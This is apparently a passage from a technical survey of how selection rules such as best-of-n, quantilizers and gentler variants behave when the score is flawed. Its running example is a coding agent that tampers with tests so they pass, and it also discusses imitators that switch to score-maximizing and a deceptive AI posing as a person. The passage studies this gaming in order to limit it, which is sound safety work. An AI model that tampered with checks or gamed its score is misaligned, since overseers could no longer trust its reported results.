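Taylor's optimality theorem already settles one comparison: for a given limit on the density ratio, no rule has a higher expected score than the quantilizer. Without ties, a q-quantilizer's average percentile is 1 − q/2 and its KL divergence is log(1/q). These formulas allow a comparison with best-of-10 in two ways, first with an equal largest density ratio and then with an equal KL divergence:

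| Rule | Largest density ratio | KL divergence (nats) | Average percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 10 | 1.40 | 90.9% |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 10 | 2.30 | 95.0% |
| Quantilizer with q of about 0.25 | 4.1 | 1.40 | 87.7% |

The 0.1-quantilizer does better than best-of-10 because it makes every candidate in the top tenth exactly 10 times as likely, the largest increase either method allows. Best-of-10 reaches that ratio only at the very top. About 35% of its choices fall outside the top tenth, since all ten draws miss it with probability 0.9¹⁰.

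The difference also affects the worst-case guarantees. In the earlier example, where scores are evenly spread, hidden harm averages 0.5 and there are no hidden benefits, the best quantilizer guarantees 90. Best-of-n guarantees 100n/(n + 1) − 0.5n, which is 85.9 at n = 10 and peaks at 86.4 when n = 13.

At equal KL divergence the order reverses, and best-of-n has a higher win rate than a quantilizer. Gui and colleagues derive the distribution with the highest possible win rate for a given KL divergence. Its density ratio to the base distribution rises exponentially with the percentile, and best-of-n comes very close to this optimum. Their formulas give a maximum win rate of 90.95% at 1.40 nats, against 90.91% for best-of-10. A quantilizer does worse because its sharp cut-off gives a candidate just above the line as much extra probability as the best one.

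Beirami and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about a rule they call rewind-and-repeat, which draws candidates until one reaches a fixed score. If a fraction w of the base distribution reaches that score, the rule has a KL divergence of log(1/w) and a win rate of 1 − w/2, the same as a quantilizer with q = w. Best-of-n has a higher win rate for a given KL divergence, but rewind-and-repeat has a higher win rate for a given amount of computation. With w = 0.1, it needs 10 draws on average, as many as best-of-10, and has a win rate of 95%.

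The drawback of fixing the score instead of the fraction is that nobody chooses q in advance. A harness that reruns an agent until all the tests pass is a quantilizer whose q equals the agent's pass rate on that task. On the earlier hard bug, only the 1% of candidates that tamper can pass, so the harness would make about 100 attempts on average and always return a candidate that tampers.

Sriraman and Block propose a way to use more samples without increasing the selection pressure. They choose a limit M on the density ratio, draw N candidates, and pick one at random from the best N/M, rounded up. As N grows, the method approaches a quantilizer with q = 1/M, and its win rate, as measured by the score, is at most 1/N below the exact quantilizer's.

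The limit M holds even when N is small. A candidate has N chances to appear, and if it is among the best k it is picked with probability 1/k, so its density ratio cannot exceed N/k. Picking at random from the best 2 of 20 samples gives an average percentile of 92.9, and picking from the best 10 of 100 gives 94.6. Both have the same limit of 10 as best-of-10, whereas taking the single best of 100 would raise it to 100. An engineer who can draw more samples can therefore move from best-of-10 towards a 0.1-quantilizer without raising the limit.

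The right measure of change from the base distribution depends on the risk. KL divergence is a reasonable measure of general drift, such as a model losing skills that the score does not test. Gui and colleagues found, for example, that best-of-8 achieved a high win rate on a dialogue task while barely changing the average length of responses. The largest density ratio is the better measure for rare and serious harm.

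### Why a small KL divergence does not guarantee safety

Suppose that a disastrous action has a base probability of one in a million, and that a designer knows only that some selection rule has a KL divergence of at most 1.40 nats, the value for best-of-10. The worst case within this limit raises the disaster to some probability P and shrinks everything else in proportion. With p as the base probability, the KL divergence is

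P log(P/p) + (1 − P) log((1 − P)/(1 − p))

At P = 12.9%, the first term is about 1.52 and the second about −0.12. They add up to 1.40 nats, so the 1.40-nat limit allows a probability of nearly 13%. Best-of-10 itself can raise the probability to at most one in 100,000, because it also limits the density ratio.

| n | KL limit (nats) | Highest probability the KL limit allows | Highest probability the density-ratio limit allows |
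|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 6.3% | 0.0004% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 12.9% | 0.001% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 27% | 0.0064% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 38% | 0.0256% |

The two limits differ so much because a logarithm grows slowly. Even if the disaster becomes 129,000 times as likely, the logarithm of that factor is only about 11.8, and it has a weight of only 13% in the average. Under the KL limit, starting with a safer model hardly helps. If the disaster had a base probability of one in a billion, a KL limit of 1.40 nats would still allow a probability of about 8%, while the density-ratio limit would fall a thousandfold to one in 100 million.

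Other measures fall between the two. The chi-squared divergence is the average, over the base distribution, of the squared difference between the density ratio and 1, so it penalizes large ratios more heavily than KL divergence does. Mroueh shows that it is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) for best-of-n, or about 4.3 at n = 10. A distribution within that limit could give the one-in-a-million disaster a probability of about 0.2%. Mroueh also bounds the Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL divergence and gives more weight to large ratios as its order rises. As the order goes to infinity, the bound for best-of-n approaches log n, the logarithm of the density-ratio limit.

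Best-of-n also satisfies the stronger limit, so its KL divergence is no reason for alarm. But having the same KL divergence does not make another method, such as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, equally safe. KL limits can also fail to protect average performance when the score has heavy-tailed errors, which the next section covers.

### Best-of-n and the tampering agent

In the bug-fixing example with 1% tampering, best-of-n selects tampering on the hard bug whenever at least one of the n candidates tampers. This happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 9.6% for n = 10 and 63% for n = 100. It passes 50% at n = 69.

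On the easy bug, tampering wins about 2% of the time at either value of n. An intermediate bug, which an honest 1% of candidates solve, gives a further comparison. In each case chance decides between tied candidates:

| Rule | Hard bug, no honest passes | Intermediate bug, 1% honest passes | Easy bug, 49% honest passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 9.6% | 9.1% | 2% |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 10% | 10% | 2% |
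| Best-of-100 | 63% | 43% | 2% |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 100% | 50% | 2% |

Best-of-n tampers no more often than the matching quantilizer here, but it is no better at detecting tampering. On the hard bug, 37% of batches of 100 happen to contain no tampering candidate, and best-of-100 avoids tampering only in those batches. Stronger selection helps on the intermediate bug, where best-of-100 raises the chance of an honest working repair from 1% to 43%. Limiting n to 10 gives up most of that gain, since the chance is then only 9%.

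The base model's rate of gaming matters as much as n. If GPT-5 took shortcuts on each of Zhong and colleagues' altered short problems at its overall rate of 2.9%, best-of-10 would return a shortcut about 25% of the time. At the 76% rate for their multi-file tasks, best-of-2 would return one 94% of the time. Rates probably vary between tasks, which would make both increases smaller, because extra samples change little on a task where the model almost always takes the shortcut or almost never does.

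## How selection on a flawed score fails, and gentler rules

The density-ratio limits hold for any errors in the score, so they describe the worst case. The usual effect of selection depends on how those errors are distributed among the candidates. Modest errors spread over all candidates only reduce the benefit of drawing more samples. Large errors on a few candidates can make true performance rise with n and then fall. Researchers have proposed several gentler rules to prevent this fall.

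### The winner's curse

A candidate's score can be treated as its true quality plus an error. The highest scorer out of many candidates probably has both good quality and an error in its favor, so its score tends to overstate its quality even if the score is right on average. This effect is called the winner's curse.

Selection can still improve quality despite the curse. Suppose quality and error are independent and follow the same bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, half of the winner's score is then error, so the score is twice the quality, but the winner's quality still improves as n grows.

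Suppose the score is exactly right for 99% of candidates but far too high for the other 1%, by varying amounts unrelated to their quality. Whenever a batch contains any of these overrated candidates, one of them wins, and on average it is no better than a random draw.

| n | Winner's score, bell-curve errors | Winner's quality, bell-curve errors | Winner's quality, rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|---|
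| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.00 |

At n = 10, the score with rare huge errors works better because most batches contain none of those errors. The winner's quality peaks at about 1.53 when n is a little over 20, and by n = 1,000 selection has no remaining benefit. Someone who tested both scores on a handful of candidates would probably prefer this one, even though it fails at larger n.

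### Overoptimization and heavy-tailed errors

Overoptimization occurs when stronger selection keeps raising the score but lowers performance on the true goal. The best-known measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they treated the ratings of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true goal. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it, then used them to select the best of up to 60,000 answers. As the number of answers grew, the small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's ratings rose, levelled off and often fell.

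They fitted the best-of-n curves with a simple formula. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base distribution, the gain in true reward is

d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance. Because the KL divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n, the fall is slow. If the peak came at n = 100, the formula would put the return to zero at about 5 million samples. These were smooth averages over many prompts, so they don't rule out a much faster fall on a particular task.

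Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso studied a more extreme failure in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people optimize for it. The paper considers scores with heavy-tailed errors, meaning that extreme errors become rare more slowly than an exponential curve would predict. It proves that with such errors, a model can reach an arbitrarily high score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model while being no more useful. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, loosening the KL penalty does lead to high true quality.

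Suppose an output whose score is a million points too high has a base probability of one in a trillion. Raising that probability to 0.1% adds 1,000 points to the average score but only 0.02 nats of KL divergence. The other 99.9% of outputs are the same as before, so true quality hardly changes.

Kwa and colleagues also examined several public reward models and found that the tails of their scores were consistent with light-tailed error. A count of passed tests has a maximum, so its errors can't be arbitrarily large. Selecting on it can still fail in a similar way, because a candidate that tampers with the tests will beat every honest one if it alone reaches the maximum.

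### How best-of-n's guarantee depends on n

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) bounds how far best-of-n can fall short of a better distribution over candidates that one would like to match. The bound depends on ε, the root-mean-square difference between the score and the true reward over the base distribution, and on the coverage coefficient C. C is the ratio of a candidate's probability under the better distribution to its probability under the base distribution, averaged over candidates from the better distribution. A small C means that good candidates are easy to find by sampling. If a model solves a task 20% of the time and the better distribution contains only its correct solutions, each correct solution is five times as likely as under the base distribution, so C = 5.

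With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, the shortfall in expected true reward is at most

C/n + √n × ε

The first term shrinks as n grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good candidate. The second term grows because selection seeks out errors, and it follows from the density-ratio limit:

1. The expected size of the error after selection is the base average of the density ratio times the size of the error.
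2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most ε times the square root of the average squared density ratio.
3. The density ratio of best-of-n averages 1 and never exceeds n, so its average square is at most n. This gives √n × ε.

Huang and colleagues also prove that the second term is unavoidable in the worst case. A simple example gives a loss of the same form. Suppose a fraction 1/n of candidates have scores that are too high by g, and all other scores are correct. The mean squared error, ε², is g²/n, so g equals √n × ε. About 63% of batches of n contain at least one overrated candidate, and if overrated candidates score highest, the loss in each of those batches is about g.

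On the hard bug, the 1% of candidates that tamper have a perfect score and a true value of zero. If every other score is correct, ε is only 0.1, so the score would look accurate in most tests. But √n × ε reaches 1 at n = 100, and from there the bound guarantees nothing.

Performance keeps improving at large n on tasks where the highest-scoring candidates really are the best. But for each n, the proof constructs a task on which best-of-n does badly, so someone who knows only C and ε cannot rule out a fall in performance.

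Because n controls both terms, the best n is a compromise between them. With C = 5 and ε = 0.01, the two terms are equal when n is about 63, where the bound is about 0.16. Huang and colleagues show that the smallest shortfall any method can guarantee is around √C × ε, or 0.02 in this example. Best-of-n cannot reach that level in general, even with the best n.

The gap nearly closes when the true reward is binary, as it is for a maths answer that is either right or wrong. Every correct answer then has the same density ratio in the better distribution, and the first term of the bound falls exponentially, as e^(−n/C). In the same example, about 23 samples bring the bound below 0.06. The reward for fixing a bug is also nearly binary, so a well-chosen n may work nearly as well there as a more complicated rule.

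### A rule that does not get worse with more samples

Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism, which has one setting for the amount of computation and another for the selection pressure. The second setting, β, makes selection gentler as it increases. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw n candidates and score them.
2. Give each candidate a weight of (S − λ)/β, or zero if its score S is below λ. Choose the cut-off λ so that the weights average 1.
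3. Go through a second batch of n candidates, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted. If none is accepted, return one further random draw.

The weight is the candidate's density ratio, apart from sampling error. It rises linearly from zero at the cut-off, whereas a quantilizer's ratio jumps to its maximum there. With scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β = 0.02, the ratio rises from 0 at the 80th percentile to 10 at the top. The average percentile is 93.3, between best-of-10 at 90.9 and the 0.1-quantilizer at 95. If the top 1% of candidates all involve tampering, the rule selects one of them 9.8% of the time, which is no real improvement on either.

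Its advantage is that more samples only bring the result closer to this fixed distribution, so for a given β the guarantee holds for every sufficiently large n. With the right β, the guarantee matches the best possible one up to a constant factor, but choosing that β requires knowing C and ε.

The straight-line shape comes from a chi-squared divergence penalty, whereas a KL penalty makes the weights grow exponentially with the score. Huang and colleagues note that exponential weights can fall short of the best guarantee at every penalty strength, and that sampling from them this way can take exponentially many draws.

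The experiments used GSM8K (school word problems), the mathematics and chemistry parts of the multiple-choice exam MMLU, and MATH (competition problems). The researchers generated 20,000 responses to each prompt and resampled from them. The table shows their results for one base model, Phi-3-Mini, with a budget of 8,192 samples. Each cell gives the percentage lift in accuracy over the base model, first for best-of-n and then for InferenceTimePessimism:

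| Task | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma-RM (2B) | Llama-RM (3B) | ARMO-RM (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −5.6 / 0.9 | 4.1 / 5.6 | 12.1 / 12.0 | 13.1 / 12.4 |
| MMLU | −5.6 / −0.7 | 7.6 / 14.3 | 25.4 / 24.5 | 16.2 / 21.1 |
| MATH | 3.3 / 3.4 | 15.4 / 18.4 | 41.7 / 41.5 | 21.7 / 26.7 |

The columns are reward models, with sizes in billions of parameters. With the weakest reward model, best-of-n did worse than no selection on two of the three tasks, and the gentler rule removed most or all of that loss. With Llama-RM there was almost no difference. Many of the gaps are within the margin of error, which is about 5 or 6 points on MMLU. The comparison also favours the gentler rule, because the researchers used its best β but kept best-of-n at 8,192 samples instead of using its best n.

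Sriraman and Block observe that in these experiments, best-of-n with a well-chosen n was mostly more accurate than InferenceTimePessimism or needed fewer samples. They argue that the theory used the wrong measures of error and performance. Developers usually train reward models on comparisons between pairs of answers, so only the order of the scores has a clear meaning. Multiplying every score by ten changes ε but not which candidate best-of-n picks. In their analysis, which measures both the score's error and the final performance by pairwise comparisons, best-of-n is optimal when n is well chosen but still fails when n is too large, and InferenceTimePessimism can be arbitrarily worse than their own regularized rule.

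### Finding the best n

If performance rises and then falls, a developer needs to know where the peak is. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that would make this easy. It concerns the expected true reward as n grows, and claims that this either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. The theorem is false in that generality. Suppose that a judge ranks code fixes as follows, from the bottom up:

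- 79% do not work.
- 19.99% are good repairs.
- 1% tamper with the tests in a way the judge likes.
- 0.01% are outstanding repairs, which the judge likes even more.

The chance that best-of-n returns a real repair is 20% at n = 1 and 81% at n = 10. It falls to 8% at n = 300, when best-of-n usually selects tampering instead, and recovers to 63% at n = 10,000, when outstanding repairs begin to appear, so it has two turning points. The published proof mistakenly applies a result about a fixed function to a function that changes with n.

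The conclusion does hold for best-of-n if the true reward itself has at most one turning point as the score's percentile rises. Let r(u) be the average true reward at percentile u, and let r′(u) be its slope. Going from n to n + 1 samples changes the expected true reward by

∫ r′(u) uⁿ(1 − u) du

This is a weighted sum of the slopes, and raising n shifts the weight towards higher percentiles. If the slope is positive up to some percentile and negative above it, the sum can change from positive to negative at most once as n grows. It is therefore reasonable to expect a single peak when gaming is confined to the very top of the ranking, but this is an assumption about the score.

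In Khalaf and colleagues' analysis, true reward peaks as n grows only if it rises with the score at the bottom of the ranking and falls with it at the top. Since n cannot be less than 1, going from one sample to two must also raise true reward, or else the best choice is not to select at all. The reverse pattern, in which true reward falls and then rises with the score, produces a dip as n grows, so a developer who stopped at the first decline would miss the later improvement.

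In the simplest example, true reward is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), where u is a sample's percentile on the flawed score, expressed as a fraction. True reward is scaled to a maximum of 1, which it reaches near the 92nd percentile. When the highest-scoring of n samples is selected, expected true reward rises from 0.19 at n = 1 to 0.68 at n = 12 or 13, then falls to 0.32 at n = 80.

Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm, HedgeTune, to find such a peak from data. It takes a set of candidates with both a score and a true reward, converts the scores to percentiles, and estimates how the expected true reward changes with n. It then searches for the n where the rate of change is zero and rounds it to a whole number. If the curve has several turning points, this n could be at a local peak or even a dip, so checking the whole curve is safer.

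They also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws 1 plus a Poisson-distributed number of samples, with Poisson mean μ, and keeps the best. Its density ratio at percentile u is (μu + 1)e^(μ(u − 1)), which reaches its maximum at the top percentile, where it equals μ + 1, the average number of samples. With 10 samples on average, the winner's average percentile is 90.1 and the KL divergence is 1.32 nats, both slightly below best-of-10. The rule comes within 0.007 nats of the lowest KL divergence possible for its average percentile. Conveniently, μ can also vary continuously. Best-of-Poisson does not protect against overoptimization, because a large μ leads to the same failure as a large n.

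In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of a single online post and reversed the relation between score and true reward for only the top 5% to 20% of them. Performance under best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson rose and then fell, and HedgeTune found the peaks. Even with only the top 5% reversed, a gentler rule called soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more expected reward than best-of-n from about 50 samples onwards. They measured this reward as the chance of beating a random summary by at least 10%.

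In a second experiment, the researchers did not plant a flaw in the score. They trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons made by a larger one, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong, and scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 general instructions. With some of the small models, the larger model's score for the selected responses rose and then fell as selection got stronger, and each rule, set correctly, stopped at the peak. When a small model disagreed with the larger one throughout, it was best not to select at all.

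All of this tuning needs some information about the true goal. Khalaf and colleagues suggest a one-time calibration with a stronger but more expensive judge. The calibration is only as reliable as that judge, and it makes sense when it is practical to check a sample of candidates carefully but not all of them. The sample must also include enough candidates from the part of the ranking where the selection rule makes its choices. METR's maintainers reviewed 296 code fixes, and a random set of that size would contain only about three candidates from the top 1%, where best-of-100 makes about 63% of its choices. Running the selection rule at several values of n and reviewing the winners would be more informative.

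### Choosing below the top

A gentler rule can also use many samples without always taking the highest scorer. The simplest is the random pick from the best k of n candidates introduced earlier, which gives each candidate a density ratio of

(n/k) × P(fewer than k of the other n − 1 candidates score higher)

Since a probability is at most 1, the ratio cannot exceed n/k. This limit holds whatever the score's errors are. In Sriraman and Block's version, k grows in proportion to n, and they prove that its performance guarantee does not decay with more samples.

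Another option is to discard the highest-scoring candidates. A rule might take the candidate with the second-highest score, or the highest-scoring one below the 99th percentile. This assumes that the largest errors are rare and sit at the extreme top. A designer who knew the full distributions of quality and error could calculate the best percentile and choose the candidate there, with no randomness. But small mistakes about those distributions can change the best percentile considerably.

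The coding example shows how these rules differ. On the hard bug, 1% of candidates tamper and no honest candidate passes. On the intermediate bug, another 1% are honest and pass:

| Rule | Tampering, hard bug | Tampering, intermediate bug | Honest repair, intermediate bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 9.6% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Best-of-100 | 63% | 43% | 43% |
| Random pick from best 10 of 100 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
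| Second-best of 10 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Second-best of 100 | 26% | 30% | 30% |

Taking the second-best of 10 nearly eliminates tampering on the hard bug, because a batch of 10 rarely contains two tampering candidates. It also loses nearly every honest repair on the intermediate bug. In each row, tampering and honest repair are equally likely on that bug, because both get the same score. A rule that uses only the score can change how often it returns a passing candidate, but not what share of those candidates are honest.

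Soft best-of-n, the rule in Khalaf and colleagues' experiments, accounts for the size of score differences. It draws n candidates and picks one with probability proportional to e^(λS), where S is the candidate's score. At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely, which is equivalent to no selection, and as λ grows the rule approaches best-of-n.

If scores lie between 0 and 1, this rule also limits the density ratio to a value that does not grow with n. A candidate's ratio is highest when it scores 1 and all the others score 0. The ratio is then ne^λ/(e^λ + n − 1), which is at most the smaller of n and e^λ. Setting λ to 2.3 therefore keeps every density ratio at or below about 10, even with thousands of samples.

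The rule is much gentler than that when scores are close together. If tampering candidates on the hard bug pass all the tests and honest ones pass 90%, soft best-of-n with λ = 2.3 and a large batch picks a tampering candidate only 1.3% of the time. If the harness instead scores each candidate 1 for passing everything and 0 otherwise, it picks one 9.2% of the time. Soft best-of-n gives little weight to small differences in score, which is a mistake if the last failing test is the one that checks the reported bug.

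It is also harder to tune because it has two settings. Khalaf and colleagues' theorem does not cover it, and they report that HedgeTune became numerically unstable on it when they used standard estimates of the distribution.

### Penalizing unusual candidates

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, assume that a reward model is accurate on typical responses and makes its worst mistakes on unusual ones. Their method, caution, estimates how unusual each response is, which the score does not measure, and subtracts a penalty for unusualness from the score.

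A reward model computes long lists of internal numbers before scoring a response. Yu and colleagues train a second, smaller network on the base model's ordinary responses to predict some of these numbers. The smaller network predicts well on responses like those and poorly on unfamiliar ones. The rule multiplies the size of its error by a chosen weight, subtracts this penalty from each candidate's score, and takes the candidate with the highest result.

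They tested the method with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and up to 512 samples. They trained the penalty only on GSM8K, then applied it to harder mathematics (MATH-500) and to a mixed set of reasoning problems (BigBench-Hard). Each cell shows the peak accuracy, followed by the accuracy at n = 512:

| Task | Score alone | Score with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
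| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the fall on GSM8K. On the other two tasks, ignoring the reward model's score and picking the most typical response worked best. The reward model was evidently a poor guide there, so these results are weak evidence about how to use a fairly good score more carefully. Part of the gain may also come from formatting. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the response that the reward model scored highest among 1,000 was long, wrong and in the wrong format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place. In an example from another question, the penalty raised a short, correct response in the required format from 976th place to first.

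The penalty worked better when the smaller network predicted the reward model's own features (81.0% accuracy at n = 512) than when it predicted the output of a random network (74.9%). A larger predictor made smaller errors but led to worse answers, probably because it also learned to predict unusual responses.

Caution works less well if gaming is common. If a model often hard-codes test answers, hard-coding looks typical, so the penalty would not catch it and might lower the score of an honest but unusual repair. The penalty also adds no new limit on the density ratio, which can still reach n.

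### Adjusting the pressure for each prompt

A single setting may be too gentle for some prompts and too strong for others. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) propose a rule that adjusts the strength of selection to the distribution of scores near the maximum. They call this distribution heavy-tailed when many candidates score close to the maximum, whereas Kwa and colleagues studied heavy-tailed errors. In their analysis, gentle selection works better when many candidates score near the maximum, and stronger selection works better when high scores are rare.

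The rule draws n candidates and scales their scores to lie between 0 and 1. It then estimates how crowded the top is, κ, by comparing how far the top √n scores fall below 1 with how far the next score does. The rule uses κ to set the candidates' weights somewhere between two schemes, then picks a candidate at random according to those weights. When κ is small, the weights grow exponentially with the score, as in soft best-of-n. When κ is large, they grow linearly, similar to InferenceTimePessimism.

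Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails with up to 1,024 samples on GSM8K, MATH, parts of MMLU and a set of general instructions, using four reward models. In most of their plots, performance eventually declined with best-of-n and soft best-of-n, and stopped improving early with InferenceTimePessimism. Best-of-Tails generally reached a higher peak than InferenceTimePessimism and avoided the decline. For some combinations of model and task, it only matched the better of the fixed rules.

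These tests, like those of Huang, Khalaf, Yu and their colleagues, used written answers to single prompts, which covered mathematics, multiple choice, summaries or short instructions. None involved an agent that edits files or calls tools, and nearly all used reward models as scores. They also drew far more samples than is usual for agents, where one candidate may take dozens of tool calls. Hsu and colleagues warn that their estimate of κ can be unreliable below 50 samples.

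The estimate also breaks down on a score like the share of tests passed, because a perfect candidate has a gap of zero. On the easy bug, where half of all candidates pass, the top √n scores and the next one down are normally all perfect, so the formula divides zero by zero and gives no value for κ. On the hard and intermediate bugs, perfect candidates are rare, so in a batch of 100 the next score down is almost always imperfect. A single perfect candidate then makes κ infinite, which reduces the rule to straight-line weights. If the remaining candidates pass 90% of the tests and λ = 0.01, a setting from one of Hsu and colleagues' tests, a perfect candidate gets only 1.11 times the weight of a failing one. Tampering stays close to 1% on the hard bug, but on the intermediate bug the rule would return a failing candidate about 98% of the time.

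## Can a language model serve as the trusted distribution?

Selection can multiply the harm in the base distribution by up to n for best-of-n and up to 1/q for a quantilizer. These bounds are useful only if someone knows that the harm in the base distribution is low. A designer could take the base distribution from recorded human work, from a pretrained model that imitates the people who wrote its training text, or from a model trained further by reinforcement learning, like those in deployed agents. Human work is the easiest of the three to trust but the hardest to sample from, while deployed models are the easiest to sample from but the hardest to trust.

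### Human demonstrations

A designer can trust a human base without believing that people always act well. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, assume only that the people in question avoid the particular bad outcomes the designer worries about. For example, programmers often introduce bugs, but a professional asked to repair a function will rarely delete the tests it fails.

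Showing that such behaviour is rare takes a lot of data. If reviewers find no tampering in N independent demonstrations, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/N. A designer who wants a 0.1-quantilizer to tamper in at most 1% of jobs needs a base rate below 0.1%, which takes about 3,000 clean demonstrations to establish. To keep the chance of a disaster below one in a million, the designer would need about 30 million. For rare and serious harms, designers therefore have to base their trust in a human base distribution on general knowledge about people.

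A harness also needs new proposals for each new bug, which a fixed set of recordings can't provide. The practical solution is to train a model on human work and sample from it. Carey did this for simple games with small neural networks, and a pretrained language model can provide such samples for almost anything that people write down.

### A pretrained model as the base

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn describes how a language model could serve as the trusted distribution. The designer trains the model on text written by people, then prompts it with text saying that the author is a good person who wants to accomplish a certain task and will now describe how. The continuation is a sample of what such a person might propose. Drawing several continuations and keeping the best one approximates a quantilizer.

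With a single sample, the system is about as safe and as capable as a randomly chosen decent person. It is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve an open problem in quantum chemistry, because people rarely do either. Asking for an "extremely capable" author makes success more likely but also adds risk, since a brilliant biologist might invent something with terrible side effects. With more samples, selection first favours the same biologist on the best day of their career, then biologists more capable than any now alive. Eventually it may favour a non-human character, such as a deceptive AI posing as a biologist.

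This is why Jermyn thinks quantilizing adds little to a generative model, while the reply mentioned earlier compares it with systems that don't imitate people. Both points are right, but they apply to different decisions. A developer who already has a safe imitator may gain little by selecting among its outputs, but training a model directly on a flawed score would give up the protection of a human base. Makers of coding agents have had to decide whether to train that way.

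The same commenter also thought that the trade-off between power and safety mattered less than whether the training distribution was safe to begin with. There is reason to doubt that it is, because a prompt can specify only what the text looks like, not the facts behind it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) calls this an observation conditional. A document whose author claims to be good might come from a good person, a bad person who believes they are good, or a machine.

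Hubinger and colleagues are particularly worried about the last case, in which a model predicts the output of another AI system without its users realizing. That has become more likely since they wrote. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the training data for these models includes data generated by other models. A new pretrained model may well have seen many transcripts of coding agents, and a harness's prompt looks much more like one of those transcripts than like anything a human programmer would write. Despite this worry, Hubinger and colleagues consider careful conditioning of predictive models the safest known way to get human-level or slightly superhuman work out of language models, partly because prediction is a simple training objective.

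### Prompting as selection

In *RyanCarey's Shortform*, RyanCarey (2021) objected more generally that a language model producing human-like text can be viewed as a quantilizer, but one with a very low q, equal to the probability that a person would write the prompt.

The reasoning follows from the definition of conditional probability. Let P(a) be the probability that a document written by a person contains the action a. Among documents that begin with a given prompt, the probability of a is

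P(a and prompt)/P(prompt) ≤ P(a)/P(prompt)

so 1/P(prompt) plays the same role as 1/q. If each word of a 100-word prompt has on average a one in 16 chance of following the words before it, the whole prompt has a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰⁰. That is 400 bits of selection, compared with 3.3 bits for a 0.1-quantilizer. A limit that allows harm to become 2⁴⁰⁰ times as likely is no limit at all.

Trust in human writing as a whole therefore doesn't transfer to what follows a particular prompt, but this doesn't mean that the prompt makes harm likely. The actual increase in the probability of harm is the fraction of documents containing the harmful action that begin with the prompt, divided by the fraction of all documents that do. For a routine description of a software bug, that ratio is probably close to 1. The worst case occurs only if every document containing the harmful action begins with exactly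 that prompt.

A designer can avoid the problem by trusting the conditional distribution directly, meaning what people do when they receive this kind of task. People have often responded to ordinary bug reports, but almost never to a prompt that lists twelve software tools and addresses the reader as an autonomous agent, so the model has to extrapolate how a person would continue.

### Why closeness to an imitator is not closeness to people

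Cohen and colleagues study systems that optimize a score while staying close to a model that guesses in this way. They focus on reinforcement learning with a limit on KL divergence, and their argument has three steps.

The first problem is that an agent can be close to an imitator, and the imitator close to the person it imitates, without the agent being close to that person. Suppose a programmer never tampers with tests, and an imitator trained on the programmer's work tampers once in 1,000 attempts but otherwise behaves identically. The KL divergence from the programmer to the imitator is −log 0.999, or about 0.001 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has a KL divergence of zero from it. But the KL divergence from the agent to the programmer, which is the one that matters for safety, is infinite because the agent sometimes tampers with tests and the programmer never does.

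Standard training keeps only one of these distances small. A model trained to predict human text is penalized heavily for giving low probability to something people do, but only slightly for giving a little probability to something they never do. The second error matters to the training loss only because it leaves slightly less probability for everything else.

The second step is to explain why a good imitator would give such behaviour any probability. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how the person behaves. Each hypothesis is a program, and each additional bit of length halves its starting weight. The imitator then adjusts the weights according to how well each hypothesis predicts the data.

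Any hypothesis that has predicted the person well can be altered so that it switches to maximizing the score after some new event, such as the first task in a programming language that did not exist when the training data was collected. The two versions make the same predictions until that event, so no amount of past data favours one over the other. The altered version starts with less weight only because its program is longer. If the change takes 20 bits, the altered hypotheses together keep at least about one millionth of the total weight.

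This is why simple behaviours are the worrying ones. "Get the maximum score" and "say nothing from now on" both take few bits to describe. More training data helps only by making simple new events harder to find, and this happens extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting road conditions missing from enormous datasets.

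In the third step, an optimizer exploits the leftover probability. If the imitator gives a policy a weight of one in a million, an agent can adopt that policy completely while adding at most 20 bits of KL divergence, or about 14 nats. The divergence is added only when the agent switches, so the agent can follow the policy for the rest of its operation without adding more. If the limit allows 14 nats, the agent can reach a nearly maximal score by means that no person in the training data would have used.

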